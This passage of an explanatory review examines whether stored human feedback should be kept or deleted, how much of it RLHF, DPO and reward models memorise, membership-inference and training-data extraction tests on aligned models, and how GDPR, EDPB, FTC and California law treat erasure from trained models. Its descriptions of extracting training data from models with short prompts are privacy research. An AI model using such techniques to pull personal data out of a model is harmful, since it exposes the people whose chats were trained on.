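Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case means it could not act at all.

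Similar feedback may affect whole populations. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more confidence and then learn from users who have absorbed the result. If so, new labels are not independent evidence of what people want, because the raters have spent years talking to earlier models. Labels from 2022 mostly come from people who had little experience of chatbots, and no developer can collect such labels again. That is probably the best reason to keep some old labels even if they no longer improve a model's accuracy. For example, if raters in 2026 like flattery much more than raters did in 2022, the developer should want to know whether its own models caused the change.

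Old and new labels both contain the moral blind spots of their time, though. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that fitting models to present preferences could entrench errors nobody has yet recognised and prevent further moral progress like the abolition of slavery. It proposes using dated human data to teach models how moral beliefs develop. Chatbot ratings would need dates to be useful for this, and even then a few years of them would add little compared with centuries of writing.

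It seems reasonable to follow newer labels when someone can explain the change, for instance by pointing to new medical evidence or a rule the developer has publicly revised. An unexplained shift towards what the last model was already doing deserves more suspicion, and the developer should investigate it before giving the new labels more weight.

### Rater details make people easier to identify

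Defenders of deletion can object that this approach requires developers to keep the details that identify people. PRISM records each participant's age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, and countries of birth and residence. Five age bands, two genders, four levels of education and five marital statuses make 200 combinations, so a dataset of 1,500 people would average 7.5 per combination. Adding six categories of religion lowers the average to 1.25, and many people would be the only one with their combination. Linking all of a rater's conversations to one code makes identification easier still, because a reader can combine details from several chats. A reward model trained on such data might also memorise some of the raters' traits.

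Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent from their participants and told them not to include names or addresses in their descriptions of themselves. A developer can make similar arrangements with its paid raters. But the user who pressed thumbs-down on the ibuprofen refusal gave no such consent, and asking for their age and religion would be hard to justify.

Some methods need much less information. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models that together reproduce the raters' split. If 70% of raters prefer a careful answer to a referral, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer needs only the percentage for each pair, not codes or group labels. In tests, these sets matched the raters' disagreements more closely than the best possible single reward model could.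 *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes another method that trains on the share of raters who prefer each response.

A developer could therefore keep a date and a count, such as "7 of 10", and delete everything about the individuals. It could then no longer tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had answered. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same percentages, which protects the raters but also prevents the developer from working out who disagreed with whom. The text of the conversation would still need protection, so this method suits prompts written by the developer better than users' chats.

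### Someone has to choose the weights and the groups

The other objection is that dates and group labels don't tell a developer how to use them. Son and colleagues' theory recommends

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

where T is the number of periods, d is the number of features that determine the rewards, and B is an upper limit on the total drift. The formula assumes that the developer knows B. In one experiment, the team calculated γ from the date on which it had itself switched the labels. For a switch at step 51 of 100, that calculation gives about 0.91, and for step 81 about 0.76. A real developer might know when it changed a rule, but not when public opinion moved.

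The length of a period matters just as much. With γ = 0.95, a five-year-old label has a weight of about 0.05 if a period is a month, and practically none if it is a week. A developer could try several settings and pick the one that best predicts its newest labels, but this assumes that the newest labels are the right target.

Defenders of weighting can reply that every policy on old labels involves such a choice. Pooling all labels equally sets γ to 1, and deleting them after a fixed time gives them full weight until the cutoff and none afterwards. Other people can at least examine and dispute an explicit number. In Son and colleagues' small simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so an approximate choice may be good enough when the drift is large.

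Choosing groups is harder. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a group's average is a poor guide to what its members think. Yet the models' scores still differed by three to five percentage points depending on which group had supplied the labels. Halpern and colleagues avoid predefined groups, but the developer still has to decide whom to ask and whether to drop reward models that represent extreme opinions.

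Developers also have to decide which disagreements to preserve. If a fifth of raters prefer a more reassuring tone in an answer about ibuprofen, a model could reasonably use that tone some of the time, but it should never give a dangerous dose, even if a fifth of raters prefer that answer.

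## How much of a person's feedback remains in a trained model

A developer can delete a conversation from its feedback store, but it may already have trained several models on that conversation. All four views depend to some extent on what those models retain. If a model can reproduce the conversation, deleting the stored copy doesn't protect the person who wrote it, and training every new model on five years of stored chats is riskier than it looks. If the model has only learned a general behavior, such as answering medical questions instead of refusing them, deletion gives the person most of what they wanted. But a developer that retires old labels hopes to remove that kind of behavior. Anyone who wants to keep details about raters should also know whether the raters' traits end up in the reward model.

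Feedback can remain in a model in three senses. First, the model may be able to reproduce the text. In the ibuprofen case, only this would let a stranger read about the user's tablets. Second, an outsider who already has the text may be able to tell that the developer trained on it. Third, the feedback may change how the model behaves. In the ibuprofen case, later users would get fewer refusals, which would reveal nothing about the original user.

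### Whether the model can reproduce the text

A model that repeats a line from its training data may have memorised the line or worked it out. Any competent coding model will close an open bracket, for example, whether or not it has seen that program before. To distinguish the two, Pappu and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation. They split each training example into an opening and a target, gave the model the opening, and compared its continuation with the target. An example counts as memorised if the model trained on it reproduces the target and a control model that wasn't trained on it doesn't. Near-copies of the target also count, with up to about one character in ten changed. Training a separate control model for every example would have been impractical, so the team used a single control model trained on none of the examples.

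The examples were 6,554 short Python programs written by another model. In almost 1,500 of them, the team inserted an invented file path that looked like personal data, such as a folder belonging to "Megan Collins", and labelled the result as good. There were 100 such paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. The team then trained models on the programs with different methods, including identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO.

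| How the team used the programs | Ordinary code memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| IPO, model with 2 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, model with 7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Reward model training, then reinforcement learning on the prompts | 0.9% | 0% |

IPO exposed ordinary code about as much as direct fine-tuning did but hardly exposed the paths, so the risk of direct preference training seems to vary a lot with the kind of text. Training through a reward model protected both the code and the paths.

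The protection comes from the score being a single number, which contains none of the words that the reward model trained on. Suppose the policy initially writes one of the invented paths once in a trillion responses, and the reward model scores that path 3 points higher than anything else. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the path by e^30, or about ten trillion, so the best policy would write it roughly 90% of the time. Real training won't reach that rate, because the policy learns only from responses it has written, and in a million practice responses it has about a one in a million chance of writing the path even once.

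Cruder patterns do get through to the policy. When Pappu and colleagues lowered β to 0.005, the policy answered every prompt with only "#", the character that opens a Python comment. The team had labelled all the ordinary code as good, and 40 to 50% of its lines were comments, so the reward model had probably come to associate comments with high scores. To break that association, the team then trained a reward model on the file-path examples alone, and still found no memorisation in the policy.

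Reinforcement learning also uses the prompts, though, which in stored feedback are the user's own words. Pappu and colleagues gave the policy the first 50 tokens of each prompt (a token is a word or part of one) and checked whether it could produce the next 50. Even after 70 passes through the data with a weak penalty, it could do this for fewer than 0.5% of the prompts.

That figure may be too reassuring. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning and prompted it with only the opening of its usual chat format. The model generated a question, followed by reasoning and an answer. Among 100,000 such samples, the team found several word-for-word copies of training questions. Some training questions had also become about a million times more likely than they were under the starting model. The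 team can't explain why, since reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward a model for predicting its prompts. Standard maths questions are probably easier to memorise than someone's account of their medicines, because they resemble one another and many others online. But the result shows that prompts used in reinforcement learning can leak.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that matching characters misses at least nine tenths of what a model has retained. In one case, a model reproduced a multiple-choice question with different wrong answers. The original and the model's version scored 0.70 on a character comparison, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, but 0.99 on a comparison of meaning. Neither measure is quite right for privacy. A loose paraphrase of the ibuprofen chat would still identify the user if it kept their town, job and medication, even if it shared few words with the original.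 A near-copy with a different name and a different drug would count as a match but reveal nothing.

### Text that the model memorised earlier

Developers also use feedback for direct fine-tuning, the riskiest method in the table, when they train a model to imitate rewritten replies or the results of rejection sampling. Later reinforcement learning may not remove everything the model memorised. Pappu and colleagues took 319 examples that a model had memorised in fine-tuning and continued training it with reinforcement learning on other data. Between 43% and 47% of the examples remained memorised, whichever of three penalties they used.

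The penalty made more difference for the invented paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with β = 0.5, but fell to 46.8% with β = 0.1 and 12.6% with β = 0.005. A strong penalty therefore also preserves whatever personal data the starting model can reproduce.

Later training can make a model reveal more of the personal data it has memorised. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes rewarding a model for correct answers to harmless factual questions, none of which involved an email address. As training went on, the model recited more of the private addresses it had memorised earlier. It never produced any of the made-up addresses that weren't in its training data, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the rise. Apparently, practice at recalling facts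 also improved its recall of addresses.

A model can also memorise what it writes during reinforcement learning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that when training rewarded a model's false answer, the model kept recalling that answer and became less likely to choose "none of the above" instead. A penalty for moving away from the starting model barely helped, and the false answers persisted as training continued. The experiment tested facts, but replies to users often restate personal details. If a model writes "since you take these tablets for your blood pressure" and the reply gets a high score, training reinforces that detail along with the rest of the reply.

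### Whether an outsider can tell that the developer used it

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular conversation can run a membership inference test. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference pairs. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the score is

π(a)/π₀(a) − π(b)/π₀(b),

where π and π₀ are again the probabilities under the finished model and its starting model. Suppose training made the preferred reply three times as likely and the rejected one 0.4 times as likely. The score is then 2.6. For a pair that the model never trained on, the two ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.3. A high score suggests that the developer used the pair.

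Researchers usually grade such tests by the AUROC, which is the probability that a random pair from the training data scores higher than a random pair from outside it. A test that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, an open model that Feng and colleagues trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. For RLHF they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

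| Training | Preferred reply alone | Rejected reply alone | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| RLHF with PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

DPO is more exposed than PPO because it raises the first ratio in the test and lowers the second for exactly the pairs in the dataset. PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written, so it doesn't specifically target the probabilities of the stored ones. Feng and colleagues support this with a proof that DPO fits its training pairs more closely than PPO does and generalises less well, although the proof ignores the penalty term. DPO's greater exposure didn't come with better replies here, since the reward model scored PPO's replies higher on average.

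The pair test doesn't always work. On film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, it was close to chance for DPO models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but reached 0.77 for a much smaller one. The task was so easy that Mistral-7B could pick the preferred text over 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data. When a model already ranks a pair the way the label does, training on that label changes the model little, which leaves little for the test to detect.

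Even with an AUROC of 0.93, a match can be weak evidence that a developer trained on a particular conversation. Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 conversations, of which the developer trained on 10, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the others count as matches. The test will raise about 500 false alarms and find at most 10 real cases. It is better suited to checking a whole batch, such as whether a company trained on chats from users who had opted out. The outsider also needs the exact text of both replies and the probabilities from the starting and trained models. Feng and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 when they replaced the starting model with one of a different size from the same family, but they acknowledge that closed chatbots need a different method.

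*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It reports 18 detection tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, using texts from inside and outside the training data that were matched for wording, date and quality. For conversations from the DPO stage, the average AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The tests probably explain most of the difference. Shi and colleagues mostly used single-text tests and didn't run the pair test. When Feng and colleagues tried similar single-text tests on their own DPO version of Mistral-7B, they got only 0.54 to 0.63 on Stack Exchange. A difference between the inside and outside pairs can hardly explain their 0.93, because the PPO model scored 0.52 on the same pairs. DPO seems to leave a trace that an outsider can see only by comparing the two replies and the two models. Someone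 with just the text of a chat and access to the finished model would probably learn nothing.

In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers trained a model on maths questions by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and imitation left a much stronger trace. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes planting random strings in documents that a model then used during reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model assigned those strings barely higher probability than before, and detection was near chance, at 0.54.

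An auditor can look for changed behaviour instead of remembered text. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with its starting version by having each answer the same question many times. If the success rate rises from 20% to 90% on one question but stays flat on similar ones, the developer probably trained on that question. The method reached an AUROC of about 0.8 using the question alone, and worked less well on questions the starting model could already answer. It needs a way to check answers, so it can't be applied directly to matters of taste. A developer could use its own reward model as the checker, but an outsider usually couldn't.

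### How feedback changes behaviour

The reward model trains directly on labels, so it should show their influence most clearly. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, reward models trained on the file-path examples scored those labelled good clearly higher than those labelled bad, while a reward model that hadn't trained on them scored the two groups almost the same. A developer that deletes its labels but keeps the reward model therefore still has a model whose scores can reveal them.

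Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this in the two public datasets that describe their raters, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5, and all of a person's pairs went in or out together. The memorisation of a pair is then

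average P when the pair is in the training data − average P when it is left out,

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. If P averages 0.95 with the pair and 0.60 without it, the difference is 0.35, and the reward model depends on that label. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, other people's labels had already taught it nearly everything that this one could.

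For most pairs, the reward models predicted a rater's choice well even when that rater's labels were missing. This is good news for someone who has asked for deletion, because a reward model trained without their labels will mostly behave the same. It also means that the model will still reflect their old norm if other raters shared it.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that in PRISM, the reward models memorised pairs with a wide gap between the rater's two scores more than pairs with a narrow one. One might expect the opposite, with a reward model memorising close calls and handling obvious cases by general rules. Part of the reason may be that the PRISM training formula took the size of the gap into account, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula did not include the gap.

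The reward models also memorised details of how the researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written the replies. The reward models came to favour the style of certain language models, and when a rater had preferred a reply from one they didn't favour, they had to learn that result individually. In Community Alignment, the reward models did noticeably worse on raters with at most a secondary education when those raters' labels were missing from the training data. Nearly all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had organised to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the worse performance.

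The reward models received only the conversations and the choices, without anyone's education level or recruitment date, and still learned something specific to this group. Removing names and survey answers from stored feedback therefore doesn't stop a reward model from learning what a group of raters is like. The lower accuracy without this group's labels also supports the objection that deletion requests can skew the data.

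Raters who go against the general pattern have the most individual influence on the model. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer replies and replies that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise cases in which a short reply or a refusal won. A rater who prefers a full answer about ibuprofen mostly repeats what thousands of others have already taught the model. If another rater prefers a brief refusal, the reward model may get that pair right only because the pair was in its training data.

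Several of the team's choices affected how much memorisation they found. They trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best results on new pairs, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. They also adjusted only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the total, which tends to reduce memorisation. Each run left out about a fifth of the raters, so the results don't exactly measure the effect of removing one person. The features they examined, including gap size and model identity, explained only about a third of the variation in memorisation.

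Much of feedback's influence on the reward model fades before it reaches the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries*, the finished policy showed only about 17% to 23% of the preference that feedback had created in the reward model. The penalty in reinforcement learning accounts for some of the loss. At a fifth of its original strength, a common preference is still easy to notice in a chatbot's replies, but one rater's influence on one pair would be very hard to find.

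### Larger models and a test that would settle the question

Of the models in these experiments whose size is public, the largest has 32 billion parameters and most have fewer than 10 billion. The leading chatbots are probably many times larger, so findings that depend on size may not apply to them.

The finding that a reward model's scores pass little text to the policy probably holds for large models too, because a policy of any size has to write a text before the reward model can reward it. Pappu and colleagues again found very little memorisation of reward model data when they repeated their tests with Gemini Pro, a much larger model than their first, and with ordinary conversations as well as code. Prompts are a bigger concern because the larger model memorised slightly more of them than the smaller one did. The share was still under 1%, but 1% of a million conversations is 10,000. Reinforcement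 learning has also changed since 2024. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used method that drops the penalty, and in the 2024 experiments models trained with a weaker penalty memorised more prompts.

Model size seems to have only a small effect on detection. Shi and colleagues found that the average AUROC of the tests that needed no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Feng and colleagues found that larger models were less exposed when the task was easy. More tasks are easy for a large model, so an ordinary label should leave less trace in it. But a large model can't predict a stranger's unusual medical history any better than a small one can, so this protection is weakest for the personal details that people most need protected.

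Verhoeven and colleagues repeated part of their work on influence using a model three times the size. It memorised slightly more, and the same features predicted what it memorised. They decline to draw conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters, which seems right, because a larger reward model might learn better general rules and need to memorise fewer exceptions, or it might have room to memorise them all.

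A developer could answer most of these questions about its own models by planting feedback. It would write 1,000 fictional conversations with invented personal details, have raters label them, and include a random 500 in an otherwise normal training run. Afterwards it would prompt the model for the invented details and run the pair test and the behaviour test on both halves. Because the split is random, the excluded half serves as the control, and the developer doesn't have to train a second model. It should plant some conversations once and others many times, because each of the Megan Collins paths appeared about 15 times and a real chat may appear only once or twice. It should also divide the planted conversations among imitation, DPO, reward model training and reinforcement learning prompts, to see which of these uses leaks data.

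The number of planted conversations limits what the developer can conclude. If the model reproduces none out of n, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

3/n.

For 500 conversations, that limit is 0.6%, which could still mean 6,000 people in a store of a million. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would have to plant 300,000 conversations, which is feasible only if a model writes them. The limit also matters legally because regulators' test for whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

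Planted text can't show how much one real person's labels changed a model. To measure that, the developer has to train the model with and without those labels, unless it uses differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one record can change the result. Verhoeven and colleagues could do 25 training runs per dataset because their reward model was small. A company could hardly retrain for every user who presses thumbs-down, but it could train a full-size reward model with and without each of a few groups of raters, such as everyone recruited in one month, and then train one policy from each version.

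## Whether the right to erasure reaches trained models

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so it applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. If the ibuprofen user's conversation survives in a policy's weights, the developer may have to address the policy as well as the stored chat. If the weights hold only general patterns, the developer only has to delete the chat, the label and any copies. European regulators disagree about which is true. In the United States, regulators have ordered companies to delete models without considering what the models contained.

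### The argument that weights contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues against erasure from models on the basis of how they handle text. Software splits the text into tokens, most of them shorter than a word, and turns each one into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). According to the paper, neither the tokens nor these relationships tell anyone anything about Mia Müller.

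The legal step is that personal data must relate to a person. HmbBfDI cites things the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and the exam answers in *Nowak*. Each points to a particular person or to something that person owns. On this view, weights don't point to anyone, so it doesn't matter how good the tools for identifying people are.

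Researchers have nonetheless got models to reproduce personal details from their training data. HmbBfDI replies that a plausible detail may match the data by chance, and that an attacker can usually confirm a match only with the training data, which developers rarely publish. EU law also considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise and money, and some may be illegal in Germany.

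If the HmbBfDI is right, a person can demand that a company correct or erase personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but can't demand a change to the model. The developer must still obey the GDPR when training the model, though a violation at that stage wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful. The Danish authority took a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions.

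The argument about tokens would seem to exempt ordinary text files too. A computer also stores those as numbers that mean nothing individually, but nobody doubts that a file with a patient's history is personal data. HmbBfDI correctly points out that the right key restores an encrypted text exactly, while no key restores a model's whole training set. But that difference doesn't help someone whose conversation the model can reproduce.

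The argument about effort is better, although it rests on facts that can change. Barbero and colleagues used only a short, standard prompt in their attack. They needed the training data to confirm the matches, but a user would recognise their own conversation without it.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. It regards the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application. The same weights could then contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that only sorts support tickets.

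### When a model counts as anonymous

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. The Board considers that information can relate to a person even when stored in a form that nobody can read directly, and that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Some models plainly contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Regulators have to judge the rest case by case.

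A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer trained on:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people not meant to have access to the model.

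The EDPB gives no number, and the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose a developer trains on a million conversations, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being extractable. The chance that at least one of them is extractable is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

In this example, the risk to each person is tiny, but somebody is probably exposed. The EDPB's wording concerns the risk to each person, which helps the developer. But real risks are unequal, since a chat that appears in the data 15 times is more exposed than one that appears once. The developer has to show that the risk is insignificant even for the user whose chat is repeated, which an average rate of memorisation wouldn't do.

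Regulators assessing a developer's claim that a model is anonymous would look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used differential privacy, and how it tested the model against known attacks. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. Output filters make it harder to extract personal data by querying the model, but someone who has the weights can bypass them. If the developer's records don't support the claim, a regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

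The consequences are less clear if an outsider can tell that a preference pair was in the training data, as Feng and colleagues often could after DPO. The EDPB includes such membership tests among the attacks that developers should try, but its two conditions concern personal data coming out of the model. The outsider must already have the conversation, so they learn only that the developer used it. That is a small exposure for most people, but it would be valuable evidence for a user who had opted out of training.

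### When the training was unlawful

The ibuprofen chat includes health data, so the developer may never have had the right to train on it. The EDPB describes three scenarios for a model that a developer trained unlawfully.

| Personal data still in the model? | Who uses the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | Depends on the case; it counts against the developer if the later use relies on legitimate interests |
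| Yes | Another company | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data |
| No | Anyone | None, because the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model |

A company that adopts someone else's model can't ignore a court's or regulator's finding that the developer broke the law. It should also check more thoroughly when the model poses greater risks. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that examining how a developer trained its model would take considerable effort.

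The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) agree that the right to erasure does not reach a model that contains no personal data. But HmbBfDI assumes that models are anonymous, while the EDPB requires the developer to prove it. The EDPB also leaves regulators free to act against the training itself.

Data protection authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as that is proportionate. They may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether retraining would solve the problem.

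A regulator would find it hard to justify ordering a model's destruction over one thumbs-down rating. The case for destruction would be much stronger if a developer had trained the model on 200,000 chats from users who had opted out, and tests showed that it could reproduce some of them.

Many users will instead have agreed to the training and changed their minds afterwards. The training remains lawful, but if the model still contains a user's conversation, keeping the model means continuing to store personal data, which also requires a legal basis. Under the EDPB's reasoning, Article 17 should therefore apply to the model if the developer has no other basis. HmbBfDI's reasoning would only let the user ask the developer to keep the details out of the chatbot's replies.

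### What courts and regulators have done since

Since the Opinion, decisions under the GDPR have mostly concerned whether a company may train a model, rather than what the model contains. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court refused because it considered Meta's legitimate interest a sufficient basis. The Irish regulator, which had asked the EDPB for the Opinion, also let Meta proceed after the company improved its notices and objection form. These decisions about public posts are a weak precedent for private chats about medicines, because users have much less reason to expect a company to reuse those chats.

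Two copyright rulings from November 2025 dealt more directly with whether models store their training data. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on because it did not store them. A week later, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. Neither court was applying privacy law, and neither is a court of last resort. But the Munich ruling is hard to reconcile with the claim that splitting text into tokens prevents a model from storing it. Together, the rulings fit the EDPB's approach better than Hamburg's, because they depended on what each model could be shown to contain.

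### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the rules on training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a new GDPR article on AI. Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, opposed the article in April 2026, although the EU's data protection authorities had accepted the idea provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The May compromise text left the article out (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The article then returned under the Irish presidency, and the Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October.

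Under the changes Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data without consent when they develop or run an AI system. They would still have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

Sensitive data, such as health information, could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

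The privacy organisation noyb calls this a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) objects that AI companies' profits would generally override people's right to privacy, even for old chats and for people who were never customers. It adds that the safeguards in the Council's text only repeat existing duties. ETUCE, a teachers' union federation, made a similar complaint about a leaked September draft. Its *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) lists protections from the Commission's version that the draft had dropped, including an exclusion for children.

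Supporters answer that Europe needs simpler rules to compete, an argument business federations made for the whole package in a letter to the Council, Lewiatan's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission maintains that it is not lowering the standard of protection, according to a June draft of the Council's position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The AI article also has a narrower defence. Cornelißen notes that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, and that the new article would mainly settle a dispute about whether they may.

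How much would change depends on the balancing test. noyb expects companies to pass it automatically, but according to Cornelißen it would still be a test they could fail. noyb is right that people can already object to processing based on legitimate interests. Extending that right to every legal basis would add something, but not much for feedback data, because people who gave consent can already withdraw it.

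ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, which discusses the Commission's version, calls the right to object largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. An objection would still keep the ibuprofen chat out of the next training run.

The rule on sensitive data would matter more to developers that store feedback. A developer that filters out medical chats but misses a few could call those few incidental, but one that keeps medical chats to improve its medical answers could hardly do so. Where deletion is impossible, the Council would accept control over outputs instead. HmbBfDI favours a similar remedy, for different reasons. Output control would be difficult for developers that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters, and publishing the weights may itself pass the data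 to third parties.

The Council would also write into the GDPR that coded data isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. This exception wouldn't apply to firms that process data on another company's behalf, so a labelling firm that rates chats for a developer would stay under the GDPR even if it couldn't identify the users.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions cannot start negotiating until then. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October.

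### Deletion orders and AB 1008 in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models because of how the companies got the data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

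A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo followed the same pattern. Kurbo's weight-loss app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC did not need to show in either case that anyone could extract a photo or a child's weight from a model. The remedy was meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. This makes it broader than erasure under the GDPR, but ordinary users can't invoke it because the FTC has to bring the case. Someone who gave valid feedback and later regretted it would have no claim.

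Both orders are now mainly of historical interest. They bind only the companies that signed them, and because the companies settled, no court decided whether the FTC may make a company delete a model against its will. Federal policy has since moved away from such orders. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw those that unduly burden AI innovation.

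California has gone further towards treating models as containing personal data. AB 1008, passed in 2024, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act from January 2025 to list AI systems capable of outputting personal information among the formats in which such information can exist. Shortly before the amendment, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) suggested that Hamburg's finding might divide American and European practice. The EDPB's Opinion has since narrowed that gap.

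California's AB 1008 concerns whether a system can output personal information, whereas the EDPB's test concerns how likely it is to do so. Read literally, AB 1008 would cover a model that recites someone's address once in a billion replies. But it doesn't explain how a business should delete information from a model.

### One conversation and three generations of models

Suppose a developer used the ibuprofen chat to train a reward model, trained a policy against that reward model, and then trained a successor on the policy's outputs. The user now asks for erasure. The table shows the probable outcome under each approach. The FTC row assumes that the developer had obtained the chat by deception.

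| Approach | Reward model | Policy | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI | Not covered | Replies covered, weights not | Replies covered, weights not |
| EDPB | Probably anonymous once the chat is gone | Depends on the training method and on tests | Depends on what the outputs contained |
| California | Probably not covered | Covered if it can output the user's details | Covered if it can output the user's details |
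| FTC orders | Deleted | Deleted | Unclear |

The reward model returns only a number, so nobody can read the user's medication from it. Its scores may still reveal the label, but anyone using them this way would need to have the exact conversation and know whose it was. Deleting the stored chat and the table that links it to an account therefore removes most of the means of identifying the user, and brings the reward model much closer to being anonymous for that user.

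Developers usually build a reward model from a language model whose weights may already have memorised text. A person with the weights might be able to restore the part that predicts words and recover some of that text. The EDPB expects regulators to consider this kind of direct access, so a developer shouldn't assume that a reward model is anonymous just because it normally outputs a single number.

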